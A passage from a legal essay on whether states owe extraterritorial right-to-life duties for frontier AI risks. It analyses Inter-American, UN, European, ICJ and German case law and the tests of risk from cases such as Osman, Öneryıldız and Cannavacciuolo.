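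The committee analysed causation less thoroughly. It said that it had to decide whether the link between Argentina's conduct and the children's injuries was sufficient, and that the harm must be "significant", meaning more than detectable but not necessarily serious. It then concluded that the harm was reasonably foreseeable and that the children had personally suffered real and significant harm. It never explained how much Argentina's emissions had contributed to anyone's asthma. It seems to have relied largely on foreseeability where one would expect it to examine causation. That approach would help claimants in AI cases, especially where several developers in several countries had made similar models. But the committee could rely on an international scientific consensus about the effects of emissions, and it is unclear whether it would have been as lenient about causation without one.

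The complaint failed anyway, because the children had not started proceedings in Argentina's courts. They argued that doing so would be useless, partly because Argentine procedure has a defence that can bar claimants who neither live nor own property in the country. The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child replied that mere doubts about a remedy do not excuse people from trying it, and noted that Argentina's constitution provides a special action for environmental cases.

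Tigre and Lichet (2021), in *The CRC Decision in Sacchi v. Argentina*, report that the decisions on all five states were nearly identical. They think the committee would have risked becoming the tribunal of first choice for every child with a complaint if it had admitted the case, and they consider its approach to jurisdiction a crucial precedent. A source state would give that approach less weight because the committee decided only whether it could hear the complaint, based on claims that were plausible at first sight. The complaint was also going to fail regardless, so the findings on jurisdiction changed nothing for Argentina.

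### The climate opinion of 2025

When Chile and Colombia asked the Inter-American Court of Human Rights about climate change, the Court repeated its 2017 test in almost the same words, according to its *Climate Emergency and Human Rights* (2025), the official summary of Advisory Opinion OC-32/25. It also held that damage to the climate is cross-border by definition, because it cannot stay within the state that contributes to it.

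This extends the test well beyond Colombia's question. In the Caribbean case, damage to a reef could have been traced to a particular dredging site. Greenhouse gases mix in the atmosphere, so nobody can trace a particular tonne emitted in one country to a particular flood in another. If the test applies to such harm, the victims need not live near the source state, and the danger need not threaten one identifiable neighbour more than everyone else. Both points make the test easier to apply to frontier AI.

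In the opinion's boldest claim, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights held that the prohibition of massive and irreversible damage to the environment is a peremptory norm, or *jus cogens*. Peremptory norms, such as the prohibition of genocide, are so fundamental that states cannot override them even by treaty. The Court reasoned that people cannot enjoy any rights on an uninhabitable planet, and that because existing peremptory norms protect some of those rights, it would be inconsistent for the law to allow conduct that destroys the conditions for all of them. It concluded that every state must cooperate to end violations of the new norm.

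Under the usual definition, in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a norm is peremptory only if the international community of states as a whole accepts it as such. The Court instead deduced its finding from general principles, above all the principle that courts should interpret rights so that they are effective. This is presumably why a 2026 article on the public law site Verfassungsblog calls the finding the "most legally audacious" part of the opinion with regard to the sources of law. I-CONnect's *When Climate Reached the Inter-American Court of Human Rights* reports that the judges were not unanimous on some of the most ambitious points, and three of the seven wrote partly dissenting opinions (Inter-American Court of Human Rights, 2025).

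The Court's deduction about climate change does not justify an absolute prohibition on conduct that might lead to an AI catastrophe. An AI system that killed everyone would end all rights even more thoroughly than climate change, but the same reasoning would apply to nuclear weapons, and in 1996 the International Court of Justice could not agree that using them would be unlawful in every circumstance. The norm in OC-32/25 also prohibits causing damage, and a developer whose model has a small and disputed chance of causing a catastrophe has not caused one. The Court's deduction does not establish how much risk is too much.

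The Inter-American Court of Human Rights stated that all members of the Organization of American States should take the opinion's interpretation into account. The United States is a member, but that does not give the Court power to hear a complaint against it.

### From pollution to software

The best argument for applying the test to AI is the Court's own justification for it. In paragraph 102 of OC-23/17, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights based jurisdiction on the source state's control over an activity and its ability to prevent harm. Whatever its merits, this reasoning applies equally to training an AI model. A government that can license developers and close data centres has the same kind of control that the Committee on the Rights of the Child found Argentina had over its emissions.

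Some of the wording also supports a general rule. In its conclusions, the Court first set out a duty not to damage the environment of other states. It then wrote, without mentioning the environment, that states must take all necessary measures to prevent activities in their territory from affecting the rights of people "within or outside" it. The authorities it cited include the 1949 Corfu Channel case, about naval mines in Albanian waters that damaged British warships, so part of the rule it borrowed from environmental law did not originate there.

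A source state has a serious argument that the test is limited to environmental harm. The Court said that it was examining jurisdiction "in the context of compliance with environmental obligations", and it derived its test from duties that states had been accepting for decades. It did not say that control over any domestic activity creates jurisdiction over everyone the activity harms. It listed eleven regional treaties similar to the Cartagena Convention, and nothing comparable exists for AI. The Court also told later judges to interpret jurisdiction abroad restrictively, which is hard to reconcile with extending it by analogy to a new industry. Neither *Sacchi* nor OC-32/25 applies the test outside environmental harm.

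The claimants are right that the principle does not naturally stop at pollution, and the source state is right that nobody has yet had the authority, or the occasion, to take it further. An Inter-American judge could extend the test to AI without contradicting OC-23/17. But a judge who followed the Court's method would next ask what states have already promised each other about AI, and so far they have promised little. An AI safety treaty would therefore help claimants by supplying the kind of obligations the Court worked from in 2017, although on the Court's reasoning about protected areas, it could not create jurisdiction by itself.

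When the agent attacks a foreign hospital, only data crosses the border, whereas smoke or sewage crosses physically and a chemist can take samples on both sides. This difference doesn't seem important, because the attack still comes from the source state and may leave records that an investigator can follow.

The outbreak case is less like pollution, because the terrorist's decision comes between the source and the harm. The analogy is weaker still when a firm in the affected state downloads a model, runs it on its own machines and loses control of it, because nothing crosses the border on the day of the accident.

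### Server clusters and copied weights

A government can control a server cluster about as well as it can control a factory. The cluster stands in one place and uses a great deal of electricity, so the government can find it, inspect it or cut off its power. If a model runs only there, switching off the machines ends the activity at once, whereas a closed factory's chemicals may stay in a river for years. Knowing what the machines are doing is harder. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions, but a cluster looks much the same from outside whether it is forecasting the weather or helping to design a pathogen. This difficulty probably matters more to whether the state took enough care than to whether it had jurisdiction, since the Court and the children's committee both treated control as the power to prevent or regulate.

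Suppose the cluster stands near a border and is powered by gas turbines. If the exhaust made people across the border ill, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights would have no difficulty applying OC-23/17. It would be odd if the source state owed those people a duty regarding the exhaust but none regarding an AI agent, running in the same building, that shut down their hospital. The source state could reply that the law is often inconsistent in this way, because states agree on rules for one danger before the next.

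If a developer rents a cluster in another country, its home government can give orders to the company and the host government can cut power to the cluster, so each has some control over the activity. The Court's test doesn't obviously require exclusive control, so both might count as source states.

The source state's control depends largely on whether the model's weights stay on machines that the developer controls. If they do, every foreign user has to go through those machines, and the state can order the developer to block a user, add a safeguard or withdraw the model right up until the moment of harm. This is about as close as AI can come to the Court's idea of control over the source.

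The source state's loss of control over the weights after publication should not defeat the claim. Anyone can copy published weights, and the state cannot get the copies back. It would argue that someone running a copy in another country caused the deaths, and that it had no control over that activity. But in the pollution cases the test is control over the activity that released the pollution, even though a state cannot recall a factory's smoke. Before publication, the source state could have forbidden the developer to release the weights. Smoke, however, harms people without any further human decision, while somebody has to run the copied model, and perhaps remove its safeguards first. This difference bears on the causal link, on which the Court gave little guidance.

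Theft falls between these cases. If a foreign group steals the weights, the developer never chose to let them leave, but the source state could have required better security. The claimants would argue that the relevant activity was storing a dangerous model carelessly, much as a company might store toxic waste without securing it. The state where the thieves run their copy would also control an activity that causes harm, so the family might have a claim against that state too.

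## Courts and governments that reject the wider tests

Neither of the wider tests would help the family of the woman who died in the outbreak if it took its case to the European Court of Human Rights. The court rejected the argument behind them in 2001 and again in 2024. The United States and China are not parties to the European Convention, so these rulings do not directly decide a claim against either. But they would weigh heavily in a claim against the United Kingdom, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and any other source state could use the same reasoning.

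### Banković

On 23 April 1999, a missile from a NATO aircraft hit a building of Serbia's state broadcaster in Belgrade and killed sixteen people. Five relatives of the dead and one survivor brought a complaint against seventeen NATO members. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously declared it inadmissible in *Bankovic and Others v. Belgium and 16 Other States* (2001).

The applicants had argued that NATO controlled the airspace almost as completely as Turkey controlled northern Cyprus, and that a state's duties should be in proportion to its control, so a state that controlled only the airspace would owe people only what it could secure from there. The European Court of Human Rights thought this implied that anyone harmed by a state's act, anywhere in the world, was within that state's jurisdiction. The governments called this a "cause-and-effect" notion of jurisdiction, and the Court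 agreed that the Convention did not allow it. If every victim is within a state's jurisdiction, the words "within their jurisdiction" exclude nobody. The drafters could also have copied the wider opening article of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, but did not. A case note, *Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights Finds Yugoslavian Bombing*, adds that the Court did not rule out other grounds for jurisdiction abroad, including effects, but treated them as exceptional and in need of special justification.

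The Court also held that Convention rights could not be "divided and tailored" to fit the circumstances, so a state owed a person all of them or none. It has since abandoned that view, which helps claimants because the impact test works only if a state can owe a stranger the right to life and little else. The Court has also found jurisdiction over some deliberate killings abroad. In Carter v. Russia (2021), about the poisoning of Alexander Litvinenko in London, it reasoned that a state must not do on another state's territory what it could not lawfully do at home. But this exception covers specific acts of violence by a state's agents, with some element of proximity to the victim, and a company's training run is not such an act.

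### Six young people and thirty-three states

The bombing was a military operation abroad. The Court also heard a climate change case, which is much closer to the AI claim. In both, ordinary industry at home does the damage, and the government's fault is failing to regulate it.

Six Portuguese nationals born between 1999 and 2012 brought *Duarte Agostinho and Others v. Portugal and 32 Others* (2024) before the European Court of Human Rights. In the summer of 2017, wildfires in Portugal killed more than sixty people, all less than an hour's drive from the home of three of the applicants. Ash covered the family's garden, and one boy missed several days of school because of the smoke. None of the six was injured. In September 2020 they complained that Portugal and 32 other states, from Norway to Turkey, were violating their right to life and other rights by failing to limit emissions.

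The applicants accepted that their case fitted none of the established grounds for jurisdiction over people abroad, but asked the Court to develop the law because of what they called the special features of climate change. They argued that the states controlled their own emissions and, through them, the applicants' "Convention interests", which are interests the Convention protects, such as life and health. They also argued that the effects had been foreseeable for decades, that Portugal could not protect its people by acting alone, and that they had no other way to hold the other states to account. They insisted that this was more than a cause-and-effect notion of jurisdiction because it depended on all these features together. In substance, they were combining the two wider tests, and they cited the *Sacchi* decision in support.

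The governments replied that the applicants could not infer jurisdiction from how badly a state behaved or how grave the harm was, because a state must have jurisdiction before it can be responsible. They also argued that the case was futile, because the respondents together produced less than 15% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. That second argument would be much weaker in an AI case, because two countries host most frontier AI development and a duty on either one would cover a large share of the danger.

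The European Court of Human Rights accepted several points about climate change that would help an argument about frontier AI, but it held that they could not in themselves justify a new ground for jurisdiction. It accepted that states have "ultimate control" over public and private activities in their territory that produce emissions. It saw a certain, though complex, causal relationship between those activities and harm to people abroad, who have no part in the source state's democratic process. It also called climate change a truly existential problem for humankind.

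Its main reason was that jurisdiction abroad requires control over the person, and control over the person's interests is not enough. The Portuguese applicants were no more under Norway's authority than anyone else in Portugal was. A test based on interests would also have no identifiable limits, because almost anyone whom climate change harmed could claim against any party to the Convention. The Court thought this would turn the Convention into "a global climate-change treaty". And states could not tell in advance where their duties ended, since any decision about housing, transport or farming might bring strangers within their jurisdiction. (Foreseeability was therefore an argument on both sides. The applicants meant that states could foresee the harm, and the judges meant that states could not foresee the extent of their legal duties.)

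The Court noted OC-23/17 and *Sacchi* but said that both rested on a notion of jurisdiction that its own case law did not recognise. That left only the claim against Portugal, which plainly had jurisdiction over its own residents. That claim failed too, because the applicants had not gone to the Portuguese courts first.

### Would the same reasoning defeat an AI claim?

Probably, though the claimants would have three replies.

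Applicants could argue that frontier AI differs from the emissions in the European Court of Human Rights' climate ruling. The Court observed that greenhouse gases do not generally come from specific installations or from activities that could be labelled dangerous, whereas frontier AI comes from a small number of specific installations. A government would know quite well which developers it had to supervise, so the Court's worry about uncertainty has less force. The judges also confined their ruling to climate change and left aside "more localised transboundary environmental harm". A claim over a factory that poisons a river across the border might therefore still succeed, and an AI agent's attack on a particular foreign hospital is more like that case than like climate change.

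The claimants' second reply concerns the gap in protection. The Court denied that its ruling left one, because each state has its own share of responsibility for emissions and must answer for that share to people in its territory. This makes some sense for climate change, since every country has emissions to cut, but much less for AI. A woman in Lima can ask Peru to protect its hospitals and prepare for epidemics, but she can't ask it to regulate frontier developers it doesn't have. The Court also pointed to an extensive UN process through which states can take up each other's climate responsibilities, but AI has no treaty process of comparable weight.

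The case law is also against the argument that a source state has jurisdiction because only it can prevent the harm. In H.F. and Others v. France (2022), relatives of French women and children held in camps in north-eastern Syria wanted France to bring them home. The European Court of Human Rights held that, even assuming only France could help, this did not bring the detainees within French jurisdiction as regards their ill-treatment in the camps. Claimants could answer that France had not created the danger in Syria, whereas the danger from a frontier model begins in the source state's own territory. Morally, that difference is probably decisive, but the Portuguese applicants lost even though the emissions they complained of also began in the source states' own territory.

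The details of frontier AI weaken the Court's supporting reasons but not its main one, the requirement of control over the person. That requirement doesn't depend on atmospheric chemistry, and an AI developer's foreign victims don't meet it.

### The American reading of "and"

The United States reads the "and" in Article 2 of the ICCPR ("within its territory and subject to its jurisdiction") literally, so a state owes duties only to people who meet both conditions. On this reading, a claim by people outside the state's territory would fail whether or not the state controlled them. The government repeated this position in its October 2017 observations on the draft of General Comment 36, a year before the Committee adopted the impact test.

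The treaty's text and part of its drafting history support the narrower reading. The American delegation, under Eleanor Roosevelt, proposed the words "within its territory" in 1950. The United States was then helping to occupy Germany, Austria and Japan, and it did not want the treaty to oblige it to legislate for the people there.

The best-known argument against the literal reading comes from López Burgos v. Uruguay (1981). Uruguayan agents had kidnapped a trade unionist in Buenos Aires. On the literal reading, Uruguay owed him nothing under the ICCPR until the kidnappers brought him into Uruguay. The Human Rights Committee rejected that reading because it would let a state commit abuses abroad that the treaty forbade at home.

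Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, reached a similar conclusion in an October 2010 memorandum. He argued that the text did not compel the official reading, which was in tension with the treaty's context and purpose. He instead distinguished between the two verbs in Article 2. A state must *respect* the rights of anyone over whom it exercises authority or effective control, wherever that person is. Its duty to *ensure* rights, which includes protecting people from abuse by others, covers only those who are both in its territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The government did not adopt his view, and in 2014 it told the Committee that its position had not changed.

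Advocates of wider duties often cite Koh, but the AI claim also fails on his reading. The claim rests on the duty to protect people from private companies, and he read that part of Article 2 as applying only within a state's own territory. His reason for this limit helps claimants more than his conclusion does. He thought that a state trying to protect people in another country would intrude on that country's authority. The United States would intrude on Kenya's authority by sending police to Nairobi, but it can inspect a data centre in Texas without intruding on any other country's authority.

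The United States disputes whom the treaty covers, not whether the treaty binds it. In its *Observations of the United States of America* (2014), on a draft general comment on personal liberty, the U.S. government said it was firmly committed to its treaty obligations. Just Security's *Human Rights Law and U.S. Military Operations in Foreign Countries* points out that American officials have also long applied *customary* human rights law abroad. This unwritten law binds states whether or not they have joined a treaty. For example, the State Department condemned Soviet practices in Afghanistan in the early 1980s and Iraq's treatment of civilians in Kuwait a decade later. The U.S. military's 2018 legal handbook states that fundamental customary human rights law binds a state's forces inside and outside its territory.

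Most of these examples concern a state's own forces, but one is closer to the AI claim. In a report that Just Security quotes, the State Department accused Iran of having "materially contributed" to abuses in Syria by supporting the Syrian government and Hezbollah, so it was prepared to blame one state for helping others commit violations abroad. But Iran had armed and backed the people responsible, which is much more than failing to regulate a software company. Nothing in these statements suggests that the United States would recognise a customary duty to regulate such companies.

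Other governments also resist the wider tests, though usually without relying on the word "and". In the Portuguese case, the respondent states agreed in joint submissions that jurisdiction under the European Convention did not extend to the effects of climate change abroad. In the International Court of Justice's climate proceedings, heard in December 2024, Germany and the United States argued against climate duties towards people abroad, while various countries of the Global South argued for them. Governments tend to prefer the narrow reading if their countries emit a lot and the wide one if their people suffer the effects. AI would probably divide them in much the same way.

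### What the International Court of Justice has decided

The International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states, rejected the American reading in a 2004 advisory opinion. The General Assembly had asked it about the wall Israel was building in the occupied Palestinian territory. The Court held that the ICCPR applies to what a state does when it exercises jurisdiction outside its territory. It thought the drafters had not meant to let states escape their obligations by acting abroad. They had only wanted to stop people living abroad from demanding from their home state rights that the state where they live is responsible for. *Caution and Silence* (Jamali, 2026) reports that the Court repeated its position on the ICCPR in its 2024 opinion on the same territory.

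Claimants can use these opinions to counter arguments based on the word "and", but the opinions offer them little other support. Israel occupied the territory in question, so jurisdiction rested on the accepted ground of territorial control. A source state could even quote the remark about the drafters to argue that protecting people in Lima from dangerous software is Peru's responsibility.

The Court had an obvious chance to go further in its climate opinion of July 2025 but did not take it. Jamali explains that the judges confirmed that human rights treaties may apply abroad where jurisdiction exists, and said that the conditions depend on each treaty. They did not say how to apply those conditions to climate change. Jamali imagines a large emitter that fails to regulate its fossil fuel industry, so that rising seas and storms drive people from their homes on a distant island. The Court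 left undecided whether the emitter owes those people any human rights duty. It cited the Human Rights Committee's view that states have duties to people within their power or effective control abroad, but did not explain how much weight that view carries. It also did not address the conflict between the Strasbourg and Inter-American approaches.

Jamali sees an opening in this restraint. The Court distinguished human rights treaties from customary duties of prevention and cooperation, which apply across borders. But Jamali also notes that these customary duties come from environmental law and general international law, not human rights law. The Court's silence helps claimants somewhat, since a ruling like the one in Strasbourg would have badly hurt their case, but it gives individuals no right to bring a complaint.

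### Ramstein

Germany argued for the narrow view at the International Court of Justice, but its Federal Constitutional Court has taken a slightly wider view under German law.

In 2012 an American drone strike in Yemen killed members of the bin Ali Jaber family. The data that steers such drones passes through a relay station at Ramstein, an American air base in south-western Germany. ECCHR's *No responsibility, no consequences*, an account from the claimants' side, maintains that the United States could not control its drones in Yemen in real time without the relay station. The family sued the German government in 2014 to make it stop the use of Ramstein for unlawful strikes. An appeal court held in 2019 that Germany had a constitutional duty to protect people whom such strikes might affect. In 2020 the Federal Administrative Court overturned that ruling, finding that Germany had already taken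 sufficient diplomatic steps.

The Constitutional Court dismissed the family's complaint on 15 July 2025, but it accepted that Germany has a general duty to protect fundamental human rights, even those of foreigners abroad (Reuters, *Germany's top court dismisses complaint against U.S. drone missions via Ramstein*, 2025). This can become a concrete duty only if German state authority has a close enough link to the case and there is a serious risk of systematic violations of international law (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, *Top German court rejects case over US drone strikes in Yemen*, 2025). The court found that the case did not meet these conditions. It also left the government wide discretion in foreign policy (DW, *US drone war*, 2025).

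This is the closest any of the more cautious courts has come to the AI claimants' position. The danger passed through a facility on German soil, another actor did the killing, and the victims had no tie to Germany, but none of this ruled out a duty in principle. The second condition is the obstacle, because it covers a foreign army that runs its targeting software in a German data centre and keeps breaking the laws of war, but not an accident or one terrorist with a pathogen, neither of which is a systematic violation of international law. The duty also comes from the German constitution, so it binds only Germany.

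Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* describes a later complaint to the same court about German arms exports. That case would have been a closer test for AI claims because the government's part was to approve what private companies sold. The article argues that the court missed a chance to apply its Ramstein criteria. A ruling on those criteria would have shown AI claimants whether permitting a dangerous product can be enough of a connection.

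### A duty to everyone

Most of these refusals reflect a fear that the wider tests would make a state answerable to the whole world. For frontier AI this is hardly an exaggeration, because everyone is a potential victim if a model could help start a pandemic.

Supporters of the impact test reply that the effect must be "direct" and "reasonably foreseeable". These requirements limit the kinds of danger the duty covers, but not the number of people it protects. A court might decide that an outbreak is too indirect because a terrorist chose to cause it, and then nobody abroad has a claim. But if the court finds the outbreak direct enough, the foreseeability requirement won't exclude anyone, because a pandemic can foreseeably kill people in every country.

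A better reply, perhaps, is that protecting more people would not add to the expense. Each additional person would add to the expense of providing schools or hospitals, but an inspection that keeps a dangerous model away from terrorists protects a village in Kenya and a suburb of San Francisco at once, and the source state already owes it to the suburb. So the duty might be owed to eight billion people and still consist of one manageable set of measures. The objection keeps some force because residents can decide through elections how much risk they will accept in return for the benefits of AI, and a government that owed the duty to foreigners as well could no longer treat that decision as final. It would also face many more possible complainants. Whether these effects are a flaw or the purpose of the duty depends on what one thinks human rights are for.

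Philosophers disagree about whether a state's human rights duties extend beyond its borders. On one view, people have human rights simply because they are human. Suppose a factory's smoke makes people ill on both sides of a border. The state that licensed the factory must protect its own residents, and if the people across the border have equal dignity, it is hard to see why the border should cancel the duty. Critics object that everyone would then owe everything to everyone. Defenders usually reply that some duties cross borders and others don't. They argue that a state need not educate foreign children, but must not harm them and must restrain the companies under its authority from harming them.

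On the rival view, human rights are the conditions on which a state may hold power over people, including the power to tax them, make laws for them and imprison them. A state has no such power over someone downwind in another country. It may owe him compensation, or owe his government an apology, but on this view those duties do not come from human rights. Samantha Besson, whom Jamali lists among the critics of the wider tests, defends a view of this kind. It need not depend on citizenship, since a tourist is also subject to the laws of the country he visits, and it explains quite well why occupation and custody are the settled grounds for jurisdiction.

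Frontier AI somewhat weakens the case for the political view. A decision to license a model may affect a foreigner's safety more than most of her own parliament's laws do, yet she has no vote on it. A defender would say that she is affected but not governed, because nobody is asking her to obey. That reply is consistent, but it gives the least protection to the person with the least say. The view that rights come from being human avoids this result and seems the better account of what states ought to do. But that doesn't show that governments agreed to it when they signed treaties with jurisdiction clauses, and the judges in Strasbourg were interpreting such a treaty.

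The bodies themselves divide as follows.

| Body | Link it accepts between a state and a person abroad | Consequence for a claim about AI hosted in the source state |
|---|---|---|
| Human Rights Committee | Control of territory or of the person, or a direct and reasonably foreseeable impact on the right to life | Possible, depending on what "direct" means |
| Inter-American Court | The accepted grounds, or control over the activity that causes the harm | Possible, but so far the Court has applied the test only to environmental harm |
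| Committee on the Rights of the Child | The Inter-American test, with reasonable foreseeability | Possible for children, with the same limit |
| African Court | The Human Rights Committee's wording on activities with an impact abroad | Possible, but the Court's case concerned victims at home |
| European Court of Human Rights | Control of territory or of the person, with narrow exceptions such as targeted killings by state agents | Likely to fail |
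| International Court of Justice | Exercise of jurisdiction outside the state's territory, on conditions that depend on the treaty | Undecided |
| German Constitutional Court | Sufficient connection to German state authority and a serious danger of systematic violations of international law | Possible for some military uses, unlikely for accidents or terrorism |
| United States government | Under the ICCPR, none: the person must be in the state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction | Fails |

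## How likely and how near a danger to life must be

If a court accepts that people abroad are within the source state's jurisdiction, the second step is to show sufficient risk. For the family of the woman who died in the outbreak, this depends on what the government knew, or should have known, before her death. Her neighbour, who is alive and afraid of the next outbreak, must also show victim status, meaning that the state's failure actually affects him or puts him at sufficiently near risk. Courts and committees have dealt with both questions in cases about a stalker, a rubbish tip and nuclear power stations, nearly always between a state and its own residents.

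### Breach without a death

A state may violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The UN Human Rights Committee sets out this rule in paragraph 7 of General Comment 36, which extends states' duties to "reasonably foreseeable threats and life-threatening situations". Paragraph 6 defines a deprivation of life as harm that ends a life and that someone intended, or could have foreseen and prevented, so a threat that never materialises is not a deprivation of life. But Article 6 also requires the law to protect life, and a state can fail to do that while everyone survives. The African Court has adopted the same rule.

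"Reasonably foreseeable" is a fairly low threshold. The danger need not be close, and the authorities need not know who will die. But under the UN Human Rights Committee's wording, the more a state has to do for one person, the more closely the danger must concern that person. The duty to pass protective laws covers all reasonably foreseeable threats, while urgent measures such as round-the-clock police protection are for people under a "specific threat". Someone who wants to stop a deportation must normally face a personal risk, and general conditions in the receiving country are enough only in the most extreme cases.

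In paragraph 21, the Committee refers first to reasonably "foreseeable" threats from private persons, then to reasonably "foreseen" threats from criminals and armed groups. If the change was deliberate, the second duty would cover only threats that someone in government had recognised. It was probably a drafting error, since such a rule would give governments a reason not to look for threats.

### The teacher and the police

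The European Court of Human Rights uses a stricter formula, from a case about a London schoolteacher named Paget-Lewis. He became obsessed with a pupil, Ahmet Osman, photographed him, gave him presents and took his surname. The school told the police in the spring of 1987. Over the following months somebody repeatedly vandalised the Osmans' home, and in December the teacher drove into a car carrying another boy. In March 1988 he shot Ahmet, who survived, and killed Ahmet's father.

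In Osman v. United Kingdom (1998), the Court held that a state fails in its duty if the authorities knew, or ought to have known, of a "real and immediate risk" to the life of an identified person or persons from someone else's crimes, and did not take reasonable steps within their powers to avoid it. The Court rejected the British government's proposed test, which was much harder to meet because it required gross negligence or wilful disregard. But it limited the duty to real and immediate risks because it thought that making the police act on every claimed risk to life would impose an impossible or disproportionate burden.

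The family lost because the Court found no point at which the police should have known that the Osmans' lives were in danger. Nothing linked the teacher to the vandalism, a psychiatrist had found no mental illness, and his threats were vague or seemed to be about other people. The Court judged the police on what they could have known at the time, not on how these signs looked after the shooting.

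"Immediate" is fairly easy to define when one man endangers one family, but much harder to define for an industrial hazard, where nothing may happen for twenty years and then dozens of people die in one morning.

### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004) concerned a hazard of that kind. When Istanbul began dumping household refuse at Ümraniye in the early 1970s, the nearest houses were about 3.5 km away. Poor families gradually built homes closer to the site without permission, until some stood fifty metres from the waste. Maşallah Öneryıldız built a house there in 1988 and lived in it with twelve relatives.

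In 1991 the district council, which was preparing to sue the city and other districts over the tip, asked a court to appoint experts. Their report of 7 May warned that decomposing waste produces methane, which can explode when it mixes with air, and that the tip had no means of preventing an explosion. "May God preserve us," they wrote, because there were homes so near. In early June the city and two of the districts asked the court to set the report aside, but they never pursued the request. The Prime Minister's Environment Office learned of the report later that month and urged the city to fix the problems. The city did not, and in 1992 it opposed the Ümraniye mayor's attempt to close the tip. On 28 April 1993 the methane exploded. Refuse slid onto about ten homes and killed thirty-nine people, nine of them relatives of Mr Öneryıldız.

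Turkey argued that a state need not take preventive measures unless the danger is immediate. It also warned that a broad reading of the right to life would let people complain merely because they lived near an airport or a nuclear power station. The European Court of Human Rights replied that the duty to protect life applies to any activity that may endanger life, especially dangerous industrial activity. In deciding whether a state had broken that duty, the Court would consider how remote the danger was, among other factors. So people living near a power station could invoke the right to life but might still lose their case.

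The Court then interpreted "immediate" very broadly. It considered that neither the reality nor the immediacy of the danger was in dispute, even though the government had argued about both. It reasoned that the risk had existed long before the experts described it, and could only have grown while the tip kept operating in the same way. On this reasoning, a danger is immediate if it already exists and could kill someone on any day, even if that day is years away. The explosion came nearly two years after the report. The point was not especially controversial among the judges. At an earlier stage of the case, *Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges Türmen and Maruste* (2002) disagreed with the majority's conclusion on the right to life, but accepted that the experts had identified "a real and immediate danger".

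The European Court of Human Rights also relaxed the requirement of an identified victim, accepting a risk to "a number of persons" living near the tip. The authorities knew of the risk by 27 May 1991 at the latest, when the councils received the report. The Court held that Turkey had violated the right to life by not doing everything in its power to protect these people. It found a second violation in the weak response of the criminal courts, which had given two mayors suspended fines worth about 9.70 euros each for negligence in their duties, not for the deaths.

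### The Land of Fires

After an explosion, it is clear that the danger was real. The danger was harder to establish in the Italian case of January 2025, because some complainants had no illness and nobody could prove which pollutant had caused which cancer.

For decades, criminal gangs, businesses and residents dumped, buried and burned waste on land between Naples and Caserta that Italians call the Terra dei Fuochi, or Land of Fires. Much of the waste was hazardous, and some came from factories in northern Italy. According to the European Court of Human Rights in *Case of Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), the government eventually listed ninety affected municipalities, with about 2.9 million inhabitants.

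The authorities had plenty of warning. In 1996 a parliamentary commission reported that they had known about the dumping since at least 1988, and that cancer deaths had doubled in thirty-five municipalities under one local health authority. The next year a gang informer described systematic burial of hazardous waste to another commission, but his statements remained a state secret until 2013. A 2004 study in *The Lancet Oncology* reported that one district had very high rates of liver cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma by Italian standards. One of its authors thought the data suggested that the waste was to blame, and both wanted urgent research. In 2011 the US Navy told its staff in the area to take precautions.

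Italy argued that no applicant had scientific proof that the waste had caused their own or their relative's cancer, a disease with many possible causes. It did not really deny that dioxins and heavy metals are dangerous.

The European Court of Human Rights began with its usual test for dangerous activities, which now requires a "real and imminent" risk to life. A risk is real if it is serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable, and imminent if it is close in both place and time. The Court found that the risk was real and accepted that it was imminent, because the applicants had lived for a considerable time in listed municipalities where the pollution had been "ongoing, omnipresent and unavoidable for decades". They did not have to prove that a particular substance had made them ill.

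The Court had good reason to hold that scientific uncertainty about the effects on one person did not cancel the state's duty. Investigating the risk was one of the most important parts of that duty, and a state could otherwise escape the duty by never investigating. The judges linked this point to a precautionary approach.

Corina Heri, writing for Strasbourg Observers, calls this a risk-based approach to causality. Sommardal (2025), in *A Landmark Judgment*, regards the judgment as the first time the Court has applied the duty to protect life to large-scale pollution, and notes that death may have been rather remote for any one applicant. She contrasts it with older cases. In Brincat and Others v. Malta (2014), people with asbestos-related conditions could not rely on the right to life because they did not have mesothelioma, a fatal cancer, and their conditions were neither life-threatening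 nor certain to lead to it. In L.C.B. v. the United Kingdom (1998), a woman with leukaemia lost because the Court was not satisfied that her father's exposure to radiation had caused it.

In the Italian case, the dumping was certain, the substances included known carcinogens, and studies had found more cancer in the area. The only uncertainty was about the effect on each individual. A claimant who relies on the judgment where experts disagree about whether the danger exists at all is asking a court to go a good deal further.

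The European Court of Human Rights was also strict about where people had lived. It rejected complaints from applicants who had lived outside the ninety listed municipalities, or whose relatives had, for lack of evidence that the pollution had reached those places. Yet a few of the places were surrounded by listed municipalities, or lay just across a road or a bridge from them, and the government had already extended its list twice, from 57 municipalities to 88 and then to 90. Sommardal objects that the same judgment blamed Italy for failing to find out how far the pollution extended. The objection seems right, because the Court let Italy benefit from not knowing where the boundary should be, after refusing to let it benefit from not knowing about the health of people inside it.

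Still, those inside the boundary won a substantial remedy. The Court gave Italy two years to adopt a comprehensive strategy with independent monitoring. This was the first time it had used the pilot judgment, its procedure for systemic problems, in an environmental case.

### When fear of a technology was not enough

People who feared a nuclear disaster that had not happened have done much worse.

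In Balmer-Schafroth and Others v. Switzerland (1997), ten people who lived within about five kilometres of the Mühleberg nuclear power station objected when its operator applied for permission to produce 10% more power and for a licence with no time limit. They said the plant had serious and irreparable construction defects. The Swiss government rejected their objections, and no Swiss court could review its decision. The residents complained to the European Court of Human Rights that this denied them access to a court. They lost by twelve votes to eight because they had not shown that the plant exposed them personally to a danger that was "not only serious but also specific and, above all, imminent".

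The reasoning is rather circular. The residents wanted a court to examine their evidence of danger, but the majority held that they had no right to a court hearing until they had shown the danger. Judge Pettiti, in a dissent joined by several colleagues, asked whether people had to be irradiated before they could have a remedy.

Twelve people living near another Swiss nuclear plant, Beznau, brought a similar case in Athanassoglou and Others v. Switzerland (2000) and lost by twelve votes to five. The Court thought their real objection was to nuclear power in general, and that each country should decide how to regulate it through its own democratic process. Both Swiss cases were about access to a court, so neither decided how much nuclear risk the right to life allows. But they show how the judges reacted to a small chance of a very large accident.

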